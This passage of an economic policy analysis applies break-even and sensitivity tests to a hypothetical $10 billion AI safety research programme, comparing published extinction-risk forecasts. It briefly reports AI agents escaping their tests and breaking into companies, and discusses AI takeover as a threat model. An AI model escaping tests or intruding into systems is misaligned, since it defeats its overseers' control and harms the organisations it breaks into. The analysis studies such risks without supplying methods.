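| L = $100 billion | Worth $2.5 billion | Worth $14.5 billion |
| L = $10 trillion | Worth $52 billion | Worth $64 billion |

The programme pays for itself in three of the four cases, but that doesn't mean it has a 75% chance of doing so. The four cases may not be equally likely, and the analyst could change the proportion by testing more values at one end of a range. It is more useful to look at why each case passes. When L is $100 billion and B is $14 trillion, adoption provides $14 billion of the $14.5 billion total benefit, so anyone who doubts the adoption effect has little reason to accept that result. When L is $10 trillion, risk reduction alone provides $50 billion, so the adoption estimate hardly matters.

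The title and description present the $10 billion as an amount to be tested, not as money that Congress has already set aside. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in its *Innovation Lightbulb* that the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. Spread over ten years, the programme would add $1 billion a year, or about 30% of that amount. The increase is small compared with the one proposed in 2021 by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended raising this spending to $16 billion by 2025 and $32 billion by 2026. Actual spending in 2025 was about a fifth of the commission's target for that year (author's own arithmetic).

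Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS, so the industry could afford a $10 billion programme, but it may not want to pay for one. Jackson generally assumes that whoever adopts AI keeps more of the benefit, while the damage from incidents can spread to others. AI companies may therefore face a very different break-even frontier from the country's. Suppose they collect a tenth of any increase in the benefits of AI use and would bear 1% of the losses from a catastrophe. A programme that lowers the risk by 0.5 points and raises benefits by 0.1% is then worth $10 billion to the country but only $550 million to the companies. They would recover $10 billion through adoption alone if the programme raised benefits by 2%, and through risk reduction alone only if it prevented a catastrophe that was otherwise certain (author's own arithmetic).

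This is an argument for public funding, but companies have some reasons to care about safety that don't appear in their accounts. For example, their owners and employees would also die in an extinction. The argument is also weaker for research that mainly raises adoption, because companies keep more of that benefit and might have paid for the work anyway.

Funding is worth checking for the analysis as well as the programme, because donors who already support AI safety work might welcome a favourable result. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, where Jackson wrote his paper on AI incidents, funds its research from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The paper's donors include Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving, which also fund work on reducing AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Readers can also guard against bias by replacing any value of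 L or B they distrust and repeating the break-even calculation, but they can't as easily correct for a cost or harm the analyst left out.

### Agreeing on a programme for different reasons

The frontier also shows when people can support the same programme for different reasons. Suppose a safety researcher expects the programme to cut the risk of catastrophe by 1.2 points and have no effect on adoption, while an economist dismisses the risk of catastrophe but expects the benefits of AI use to rise by 0.3%. The researcher values the programme at $12 billion and the economist at $15 billion, so both should support it. Averaging their estimates gives 0.6 points and 0.15%, worth $13.5 billion. Because the frontier is a straight line, the average of any two estimates above it is also above it.

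An advocate who combines the researcher's 1.2 points with the economist's 0.3% gets a value of $27 billion (author's own arithmetic), which neither of them believes. The mistake matters more when each estimate alone is too low to justify the programme. If the researcher expected only 0.7 points and the economist only 0.15%, they would value the programme at $7 billion and $7.5 billion, and both would oppose it. Adding the two figures gives $14.5 billion, which makes the programme look worthwhile.

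Whether the addition is legitimate depends on why each person left out the other benefit. If the researcher considered adoption and concluded the programme would not affect it, the researcher's zero is an estimate, and adding the economist's figure overrides it. But safety researchers often have no reason to study adoption, and economists may never have considered catastrophe. If each left the other benefit blank, the analyst should ask both for the missing estimate before deciding that the programme fails.

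## Comparing the threshold with disputed risk forecasts

Disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe, p, affects a funding decision only when the programme's break-even value of p falls within the range of people's estimates. If one person estimates 2% and another 40%, both would favour funding a programme that breaks even at 1%, but only the second would favour funding one that breaks even at 10%.

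If the analyst ignores adoption, the required baseline risk is C ÷ (r × L). Two sets of assumptions about the $10 billion programme give very different answers (author's own arithmetic):

| Case | Loss, L | Effectiveness, r | Required baseline risk, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion-dollar disaster | $1 trillion | 10% | 10% |
| The death of every American, at $10 million each | $3.3 quadrillion | 1% | 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300 |

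The second threshold is 330 times lower, even though it assumes research that is only a tenth as effective.

A low threshold can help even people who refuse to estimate the risk. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it. Members of the third group can't say whether the risk is above 10%, but some might be willing to say it is above 1 in 3,300.

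### Published forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round from May and June 2026, which defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. Without either condition, the experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

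AI Impacts, a research group, gets higher numbers from a different question. It asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. About 10% of the people invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

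The median had been 5% in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which AI Impacts described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The choice of respondents can shift the estimate by more than that change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered version of the question. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about extinction than most.

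The individual estimates cited here range from below 0.01% to 70%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the estimate of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as below 0.01%, but its list is second-hand and the people on it don't all mean the same thing by doom.

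News reports often lose these details. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives 2030 as the deadline for a forecast like Hubinger's. Spreading a 10% risk over four years instead of ten would raise the yearly risk from about 1% to 2.6% (author's own arithmetic). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a single 10% chance of catastrophe from MIT's expert panel, although the panel rated 24 kinds of risk separately.

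Two older exercises show that careful forecasters can remain far apart. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while IDM gives the AI experts' figure as nearly 3%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped debate and prize money would bring the groups together, but they did not converge in most risk categories. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Both groups expected evidence from the next few years to close only a little of that gap.

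Language models now make such forecasts too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. The models' training data probably included material about the surveys of researchers, so their agreement with the researchers' median adds little evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts are lower, though they concern a different event. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that they put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

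### The trillion-dollar case

AI Impacts' respondents seem to split almost evenly at the 10% threshold, since 51% gave an estimate of 10% or more. But they were estimating the chance of something far worse than a $1 trillion loss, and the question set no deadline. If a researcher expects a 10% risk to build up evenly over a century, the ten-year risk is about 1%. A ten-year risk of 10% would correspond to 65% over the century if the risk were the same each decade (author's own arithmetic).

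None of these surveys covers a $1 trillion loss, but two of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions give rough limits on its probability. The first is about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 50% chance of happening by 2035. That implies a chance of about 31% by 2035, which is a rough upper limit because any trillion-dollar AI disaster would qualify. The second is about the death of a tenth of humanity, which would cost more than $1 trillion and so gives a rough lower limit. The experts' unconditional figures imply a risk of about 0.8% over the next ten years, if the yearly risk is constant between 2030 and 2050.

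On these forecasts, the chance of losing at least $1 trillion is therefore between 0.8% and 31% (author's own arithmetic), and the 10% threshold is well inside that range. The 31% figure also covers much smaller accidents, so the chance of a $1 trillion loss could be far lower. MIT's panel doesn't settle whether the chance exceeds 10% either, because it counted $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe. At that loss, a programme with an r of 10% would break even only if the catastrophe were certain to happen without it.

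Forecasters should therefore disagree about this version of the programme. To resolve the disagreement, an analyst needs a forecast of losses around $1 trillion; another poll about extinction would not help.

### The extinction case

The table converts several forecasts into rough ten-year risks to compare with the 0.03% threshold. For forecasts that run to 2100, the conversion spreads the risk evenly over the years (author's arithmetic).

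| Forecast | Event | Estimate | Rough ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Over 10% within a decade | Over 10% |
| Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe | 20% by 2100 | 2.9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, rapid AI progress | Death of over 10% of humanity | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 | 2.2% |
| AI Impacts, median, 2024 | Extinction or severe loss of power | 10%, no deadline | 1% if spread over a century |
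| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, no condition | Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 | 0.8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, slow AI progress | Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% |
| Sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.02% |
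| LeCun | Doom, definition unclear | Under 0.01%, no deadline | Under 0.01% |

Most of the forecasts exceed the break-even threshold of 0.03%, many by a factor of more than ten. The superforecasters' forecast is only slightly above it. The sceptical group's forecast of 0.12% covers a longer period, and it falls below the threshold when the analyst converts it to ten years.

The forecasts of 10% of humanity dying also need a different threshold. If a tenth of Americans died, the loss would be $330 trillion and the required baseline risk would be 0.3%. The experts' unconditional forecast of 0.8% still exceeds this threshold, but their 0.4% forecast for slow progress is only slightly above it (author's own arithmetic).

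Most forecasts include whatever safety measures the forecaster expects, whereas p excludes the programme, so adjusting for this difference favours the programme. A reader commenting on Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasts assume governments will ban or seriously restrict AI. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel similarly expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Such forecasts understate the risk that would remain if nobody acted.

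### Where the disagreement goes

The 0.03% threshold for p applies only if the research would remove 1% of the risk. If it would remove 0.01%, the required baseline risk rises to 3%, and at 0.001% it rises to 30% (author's own arithmetic). Two people who put the risk at 0.5% and 5% would both fund the programme if r is 1%, but only the second would if r is 0.01%.

The people most worried about AI may not value safety research most. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superintelligent AI, told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building it with current methods and understanding would go catastrophically wrong. Someone who holds that view might think $10 billion of research is far too little and prefer political efforts to stop development. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may see the remaining problems as ordinary engineering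 that money can solve. Their estimates of the absolute risk reduction, p × r, could then be similar, or the optimist's could even be higher.

People who agree on p can also disagree about the value of L. AI Impacts' question combines extinction with a permanent loss of human power, which people could survive. The value of a statistical life applies only to deaths, so it can't be used to value an outcome in which everyone is alive but no longer in charge. If such outcomes make up half of a researcher's 10%, the analyst has to value them separately or use only the other 5%.

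Part of LeCun's objection, according to TVW, is that a takeover by AI is less dangerous than a few organisations controlling AI and, through it, the information people see. Research that made AI systems more obedient would not reduce the second danger and might increase it.

The choice of whose lives to count can also reverse the result. A catastrophe that killed 900 million people would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition even if none of them were American. On a national count, L would then include only the economic damage to the United States. If the government instead valued every life lost at $1 million, L would be $900 trillion and the required baseline risk would be about 0.11% at an r of 1% (author's arithmetic).

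Finally, some people think p is effectively zero. Someone who puts it at 0.01% would need the research to remove 3% of the risk. Below 0.0003%, even a programme that eliminated the risk would not pay for itself (author's own arithmetic). Break-even analysis gives such a person no reason to change their mind, so an advocate would have to offer evidence about the risk itself or rely on the adoption benefit.

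The views of critics who reject the risk forecasts altogether are harder to compare with the threshold. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast, these estimates do not come from a validated model or method. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a similar argument in her book on prediction. According to The Irish Times, she thinks the forecasts differ so widely because forecasters are clueless.

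Comparing forecasts with a threshold requires less accuracy than relying on a point estimate, but this criticism still applies. If the estimates contain no information, it means little that most of them exceed 0.03% (about 1 in 3,300). They may also share a bias. Someone who thinks the risk is very small may answer 1% because it sounds small, though it is more than thirty times the threshold. The critics' argument is strongest against a decision that depends on whether p is 5% or 15%. To rebut the extinction case, they need to give some reason to think that the risk is below the threshold, or that the research would be much less effective than the analyst assumes.

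### When almost any programme passes

A threshold that nearly everyone can accept may also be too low to rule out any proposal. Normal Tech observes that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Suppose someone proposed a $10 billion defence against aliens and claimed it would remove 1% of the risk of an invasion that killed every American. It would break even at the same ten-year risk of 0.03%. Five thousand years without an invasion can't exclude that risk, because at 0.03% per decade there would be an 86% chance of no invasion in that time (author's own arithmetic).

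Counting future people makes the problem much worse. If the analyst added 10 quadrillion future lives at $10 million each, the programme would break even by lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 trillion. No evidence could show that a proposal fell short of that threshold. Good and bad research would both pass the test, as would any number of projects unrelated to AI.

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman made a more general argument about catastrophic climate change. Nobody has observed extreme warming, so its probability may fall only slowly as the warming becomes more severe. An extra dollar also becomes more valuable as warming makes people poorer. If its value rises fast enough to outweigh the falling probability, the expected benefit of avoiding the worst outcomes has no limit, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would imply that society should spend almost everything on avoiding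 them.

A simplified version needs only the size and probability of losses. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, and each loss ten times larger is ten times less likely. Each larger loss then adds $10 billion to the expected loss, and the total keeps growing as long as the analyst includes larger disasters. If each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely, the contributions double at each step, and most of the expected loss comes from the largest disasters, which people understand least. If each is twenty times less likely, the contributions halve at each step and the total never exceeds $20 billion (author's own arithmetic). An analyst could tell these cases apart only with good evidence about events that have never happened.

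The expert forecasts for AI resemble the case in which larger events contribute more to the expected loss. The chance falls by a factor of about forty between the smaller harm event and the death of a tenth of humanity, but the loss to the United States rises by a factor of 3,300, from $100 billion to $330 trillion (author's own arithmetic). Even if the experts' estimate for the larger event is ten times too high, that event still accounts for most of the expected loss.

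A related problem in philosophy is Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doubts that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger raises the reward until the expected value favours giving up the wallet. Almost everyone thinks Pascal should keep it, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with the calculation.

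If the risk of an AI catastrophe is anywhere near 1%, worrying about it doesn't amount to Pascal's mugging (letting a tiny chance of a huge payoff drive a decision), since governments prepare for less likely events. At break-even, however, this particular $10 billion has only a 1 in 330,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Small chances of making a difference are common in public safety, but a road safety programme has thousands of separate chances to save someone, so its results average out. Extinction is a single outcome, and the money will almost certainly make no difference to it.

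Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that large spending on AI safety is worthwhile under a wide variety of assumptions, even when catastrophe is unlikely. Supporters can cite this as strong evidence for the spending, while objectors can reply that a conclusion so insensitive to the inputs comes mostly from the size of the loss. But a large loss doesn't guarantee that conclusion. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, finds that the best amount to spend falls from a large share of GDP to zero if any one of three inputs is one-fifth as large: the 1% risk of extinction, the share of that risk that money can remove, or the effectiveness of the spending.

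### Keeping the test useful

Capping the loss is one way to keep the analysis from justifying unlimited spending. Weitzman did this by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, though the answer then depended heavily on the value chosen. The $3.3 quadrillion loss in the extinction case is already capped in this way, because it counts only living Americans, each of them once. A stricter cap, equal to one year of American output, would reduce L to $30 trillion and raise the required baseline risk to 3.3% at an r of 1% (author's own arithmetic), which is above the experts' 0.8%.

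The stricter cap is hard to defend, however, because it treats the death of every American as no worse than the deaths of 3 million. People can also afford to pay for a small reduction in a risk that they could never afford to eliminate. An analyst who caps the loss should also cap the benefits of AI, because an analysis that capped only the loss could recommend accepting a serious risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner find that their planner may accept such a risk if the benefits of ever greater wealth have no upper limit.

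Another requirement is a plausible mechanism. Before using a small probability, the analyst can ask an advocate to describe how the catastrophe would happen and at which step the research would prevent it. The alien defence fails because nobody can say what the invaders would do or what equipment would stop them. AI safety research meets this requirement better, because AI agents have already escaped their tests and broken into real companies, and a researcher can try to build controls that would have stopped them. The step from such break-ins to the death of everyone remains speculative, so this evidence supports studying the risk but does not show that its probability exceeds any particular number.

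Smaller disasters could supply more evidence about that step. Harford notes that people can observe modest losses of life and money, and they may learn something about larger risks from them. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a 15% chance of a harm event by 2031 (author's own arithmetic from their answers). If one happened, investigators could see which safeguards failed. But requiring a mechanism has a weakness, because a detailed story is usually more persuasive than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less likely to be true. The analyst should therefore judge each step separately and multiply the probabilities.

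Comparing rival programmes is more useful still, because it avoids much of the dispute over L. Suppose one $10 billion programme would lower the risk of extinction by 0.002 percentage points, and a $2 billion programme would lower it by 0.001 points. The $2 billion programme would remove two and a half times as much risk per dollar. This holds whether L is $3.3 quadrillion or a hundredth of that, although neither programme would break even at the lower figure (author's own arithmetic).

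The alternatives should include programmes against other catastrophes. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributes about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and about 30% if progress is slow. With rapid progress, removing 1% of AI risk would be worth twice as much as removing 1% of all the other risk. With slow progress, an AI programme would have to remove 2.3% of AI risk to match a 1% reduction in the rest (author's own arithmetic). Doubts about the pace of AI can therefore change which programme looks best even when both easily pass the break-even test.

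L matters again when the AI programme is compared with ordinary spending, and the standard is more demanding. Suppose the government could save 5,000 lives by spending the same $10 billion on road safety or medical care, at $2 million each. To save as many American lives on average, the AI programme would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 66,000. With an r of 1%, that requires a baseline risk of 0.15%, five times the original threshold (author's own arithmetic). The AI programme would still save more lives on average under the estimates of Hubinger and AI Impacts' median respondent, but not under the 2022 superforecasters' estimate of about 0.05% a decade.

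## Testing which assumptions decide the answer

A sensitivity test changes the inputs of an analysis to find out which ones could change its conclusion. For the $10 billion programme, suppose that the ten-year risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 10%, the research would remove 8% of that risk, and better adoption would raise $5 trillion of AI benefits by 0.1%. Risk reduction is then worth $8 billion and adoption $5 billion, so the programme's benefits exceed its cost by $3 billion (author's own arithmetic, like all later results from this example).

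### One assumption at a time

The simplest test is to set one input to a low value and then a high one while holding the other five fixed. Amounts in the last three columns are in dollars unless shown as percentages.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Net benefit at central | Net benefit at low | Net benefit at high | Verdict reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, C | $8 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | +3 billion | +5 billion | −7 billion | Above 13 billion |
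| Baseline risk, p | 1% | 10% | 30% | +3 billion | −4.2 billion | +19 billion | Below 6.25% |
| Effectiveness, r | 1% | 8% | 32% | +3 billion | −4 billion | +27 billion | Below 5% |
| Loss, L | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | +3 billion | −4.2 billion | +75 billion | Below 625 billion |
| Adoption effect, a | 0 | 0.1% | 0.25% | +3 billion | −2 billion | +10.5 billion | Below 0.04% |
| Benefits of AI use, B | $2 trillion | $5 trillion | $14 trillion | +3 billion | 0 | +12 billion | Below 2 trillion |

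Changing any one of five of the six assumptions can reverse the verdict on its own, and changing the sixth can reduce the surplus to zero. The range for p is roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's answers imply for a trillion-dollar loss. The high cost allows for a delay to AI products, and the high value of B comes from Anthropic's more cautious estimate.

The range for r has the weakest support. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, so any figure is a judgement. The high value comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, in which moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, a relative fall of 32%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an even larger effect. In its main scenario, a year of safety research multiplies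 the later hazard by 0.36. Both figures are assumptions about a leading company's own research, and a government programme might do much worse. Even the central value of 8% is optimistic compared with the 2% from multiplying the chances of discovery, adoption and continued success. With r at 2%, the programme falls $3 billion short of breaking even.

If p, r or L fell to zero, the programme would lose only $5 billion, because it would still have its adoption benefit. Gains have no such limit, which is why the high value of L in this table produces a gain of $75 billion.

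A one-way test doesn't show that the inputs multiply each other. Moving effectiveness (r) from 1% to 32% adds $3.1 billion when baseline risk (p) is 1%, $31 billion when p is 10%, and $93 billion when p is 30%. Someone who tested r at a low baseline risk would wrongly conclude that effectiveness hardly matters.

Changing one input may also require changing another. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the same kind of policy lowers a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%. The hazard falls by a little under half both times, but r is 32% in the first case and 44% in the second. When the baseline risk is very high, part of the reduction in hazard makes no difference, because the catastrophe would probably have happened anyway. An analyst who raises p should therefore lower r a little, even if the research is no worse.

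### Two assumptions together

The next table shows some of these interactions in a two-way test, which varies r and L and keeps the other four inputs at their central values.

| Effectiveness, r | L = $100 billion | L = $1 trillion | L = $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$4.9 billion | −$4 billion | +$5 billion |
| 8% | −$4.2 billion | +$3 billion | +$75 billion |
| 32% | −$1.8 billion | +$27 billion | +$315 billion |

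If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the programme falls short of breaking even at every effectiveness in the range. If it would cost $10 trillion, the programme at least breaks even throughout the range. Better evidence about r would therefore change the decision only in the middle column, which is useful to know before paying for a study of r.

The table keeps p at 10% in every column, but disasters that cost $10 trillion are presumably less likely than disasters that cost $1 trillion. If they were one-tenth as likely, p × L would be $100 billion for both, and the last column would be identical to the middle one.

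Testing p alone can also mislead when the loss is very large. Growiec and Prettner choose inputs to match Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the risk, and their planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid that risk.

### All six at once

A simulation draws a value for every input, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this thousands of times. The running example has only 729 combinations of input values, so the analyst can work through all of them instead. Suppose the inputs are independent, and each has a 50% chance of taking its central value and a 25% chance of taking each of its other two values. Weighting each combination by its probability then gives the exact results that a long simulation would approach.

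The programme has a 60% chance of at least breaking even. The median net benefit is about $3.6 billion, close to the central case's $3 billion, but the average is $43 billion.

Most of that average comes from a few cases. The best combination of p, r and L has a probability of 1 in 64 and makes risk reduction worth $960 billion (30% × 32% × $10 trillion). Leaving it out lowers the average net benefit to $28 billion. Cases in which risk reduction is worth $240 billion or more have a combined probability of less than 8% but account for 60% of the average benefit before costs. A simulation with only 100 draws would have a 21% chance of missing the best combination, so two analysts could run the same model and report noticeably different averages. More draws would fix that problem but would not make the 1-in-64 case any more believable.

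Inputs whose ranges span several powers of ten affect the average most, because each outcome contributes in proportion to its dollar value. Across the ranges of p, r and L, the value of risk reduction varies from $10 million to $960 billion, while the cost varies only from $8 billion to $20 billion. The top of a wide range also affects the average far more than the bottom. Setting the low value of L to zero would lower the average by just $0.4 billion. Raising the high value from $10 trillion to $100 trillion would increase the average from $43 billion to $394 billion, though the chance of at least breaking even would rise only from 60% to 62%.

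An average can properly depend on rare cases, as it does in fire insurance, but insurers have records of fires. Here the average depends on the high value that somebody chose for L, so a study that reports only the average is in effect reporting that choice. The median and the chance of breaking even are much steadier, but they largely ignore how bad the worst catastrophe would be, so a reader needs all three figures.

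A simulation can also make guesses look like measurements. The 60% depends on the 25–50–25 weights, which are not based on evidence, and it is not the probability that a real programme would succeed.

### Research that arrives too late

Research that becomes usable partway through the decade can reduce only the risk that remains. Suppose the 10% risk is spread over the decade at a constant yearly rate, and adoption still contributes its $5 billion. The programme needs to remove 5% of the whole risk to break even, so the later its results arrive, the larger the share of the remaining risk they have to remove.

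| Years until the research is usable | Share of the ten-year risk still ahead | Required reduction in the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 3 | 69% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 49% | 10.3% |
| 8 | 19% | 26% |

If the research would cut the remaining risk by 8%, the investment breaks even only if the research is usable within about three and a half years. Some of the adoption benefit would probably also arrive late, which would shorten that limit.

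A constant yearly risk is a mild assumption. Gan instead models a danger concentrated in the 18 months when AI systems go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. A regulator can delay each milestone by at most a year before a rival catches up, so there are at most 30 months in which to learn. Getting the final model below the permitted hazard means halving its danger nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, with all the company's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes at least 17.2. If research were half as productive, the job would take more than 34 months (the author's own arithmetic) and miss the deadline even if the company did nothing else. A modest error in the productivity estimate would therefore cause the company to break its promise, because the regulator can't extend the deadline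 any further.

The case for spending the money as early as possible is strongest for methods that are likely to carry over to more capable models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives a good reason to spend early, since early knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come. But Gan notes that later research may be more productive, and that some early knowledge may lose its value as models change. For example, research in 2027 on models that nobody uses in 2032 could be useless.

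Extra money may not speed up learning much either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quadrupling the share of computing power devoted to safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. A programme that is years late probably can't make up the time by doubling its budget.

### Two official discount rates

So far L has been the damage in the year it happens, without discounting to the present. Circular A-4 requires discount rates of 3% and 7%, while its revoked 2023 version used 2%, as *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. For federal spending, the consultancy Michael Baker International (2026) told applicants for disaster-resilience grants that their rate was back at 7%, so projects would need stronger and more immediate benefits.

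Suppose the government spends the whole $10 billion at the start and the programme lowers the risk by the same amount each year.

| | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of risk reduction | $6.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Value of extra AI use | $5 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Net benefit | +$1.8 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Required effectiveness | 5.9% | 8.7% |

The choice of discount rate narrowly reverses the result. If the government instead spread the spending evenly over the decade, a higher rate would reduce the present value of the costs as well as the benefits. A budget with a present value of $10 billion at 3% would be worth $8.2 billion at 7%, and the programme would pass at both rates. The timing of the spending can therefore matter as much as the discount rate over ten years.

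The discount rate matters much more over longer periods. Preventing $1 of damage thirty years from now is worth 55 cents today at 2% and 13 cents at 7%, so a programme to prevent a catastrophe in the 2050s would have to be about four times as effective to break even at the higher rate. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 used even lower rates for the distant future, falling gradually from 2% to 1.1%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

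An analyst can easily pick the wrong official discount rate, and so should name the rule behind a rate as well as the rate. OMB (2026) published new rates in March, but they are for lease-purchase and cost-effectiveness analyses and do not apply to cost-benefit analysis of public investment. Federal agencies planning water projects use 3.25%, under the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026). HM Treasury commissioned an independent review of the British rate, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), after several stakeholders raised concerns about the Treasury's approach.

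### Work that would have happened anyway

If half of the programme's results would have appeared without it, only the other half count as its benefits. The $13 billion of benefits in the central case then falls to $6.5 billion, which is $3.5 billion less than the programme costs. To break even, the research would have to produce $20 billion of gross benefits, twice the $10 billion required under the basic condition. With central values for everything else, the programme breaks even only if at least 77% of its results would not have appeared without it.

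That calculation charges the full $10 billion to the programme, which is right for a government's budget but may overstate the cost to society. If companies would otherwise have spent $5 billion on the duplicated research, they can use that money elsewhere, so the net cost to society is $5 billion and the programme comes out $1.5 billion ahead. However, companies might spend the savings on building more capable models. If that raised the risk of catastrophe by 1.5% in relative terms, it would cancel the surplus.

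*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models how one firm's safety work displaces another's. A single provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with the firms over the fee. Each firm then decides how much training to add. Accidents, such as bad legal advice to a customer, cost the firms money, and more training makes accidents rarer.

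Each firm has a level of protection beyond which further training costs more than it saves. If that level is 100 units, the firm adds 70 when the provider supplies 30, and 40 when the provider supplies 60. The total stays at 100 until the provider alone supplies more.

Tsoy does not include public research, but free research that worked like the provider's training would have the same effect. If a public programme added 60 units to the provider's 30, the firm would cut its own work from 70 to 10 and the total would stay at 100. A programme that supplied 100 would raise the total to 130, so only 30% of the programme's work would be additional (author's own arithmetic). The provider might also cut back, which would make that share smaller.

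The model also gives a reason for public funding. The provider may invest too little, because its customers gain from safer models and its negotiated fees return only part of that gain. A subsidy can raise total training where free research would not, because it makes each further unit of training cheaper. The subsidy should go to the firms while they are still adding their own training, because they decide the total, and to the provider once it supplies so much that they add nothing. Minimum standards also raise safety investment without using public funds, though strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption.

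Tsoy's results apply to ordinary errors and explicitly exclude catastrophic risk. They also assume the firms pay for their own accidents. Companies would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, so there is less company research on preventing one for public research to displace. Displacement should therefore reduce *a* more than it reduces *r*.

Evidence from other fields on whether public funding displaces private investment is thin. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that federal medical research did not, which is encouraging, but the group advocates for public funding. Drug companies can also patent and sell what they build on public science, whereas much of the benefit of a safer AI system goes to people who never pay for it. If philanthropic funding is as limited as the group believes, a large government programme would have little of it to displace. But even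 a small foundation grant can be entirely redundant if it pays for something a company was about to do.

Companies' promises complicate the baseline further. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent systems. A public programme will seem to add little if an analyst treats such pledges as certain, and too much if the analyst ignores them, so it is better to estimate how much of the promised work will happen and when. Timing matters because public money that brings research forward by three years adds some value even if every result would have come eventually.

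### Inputs that rise and fall together

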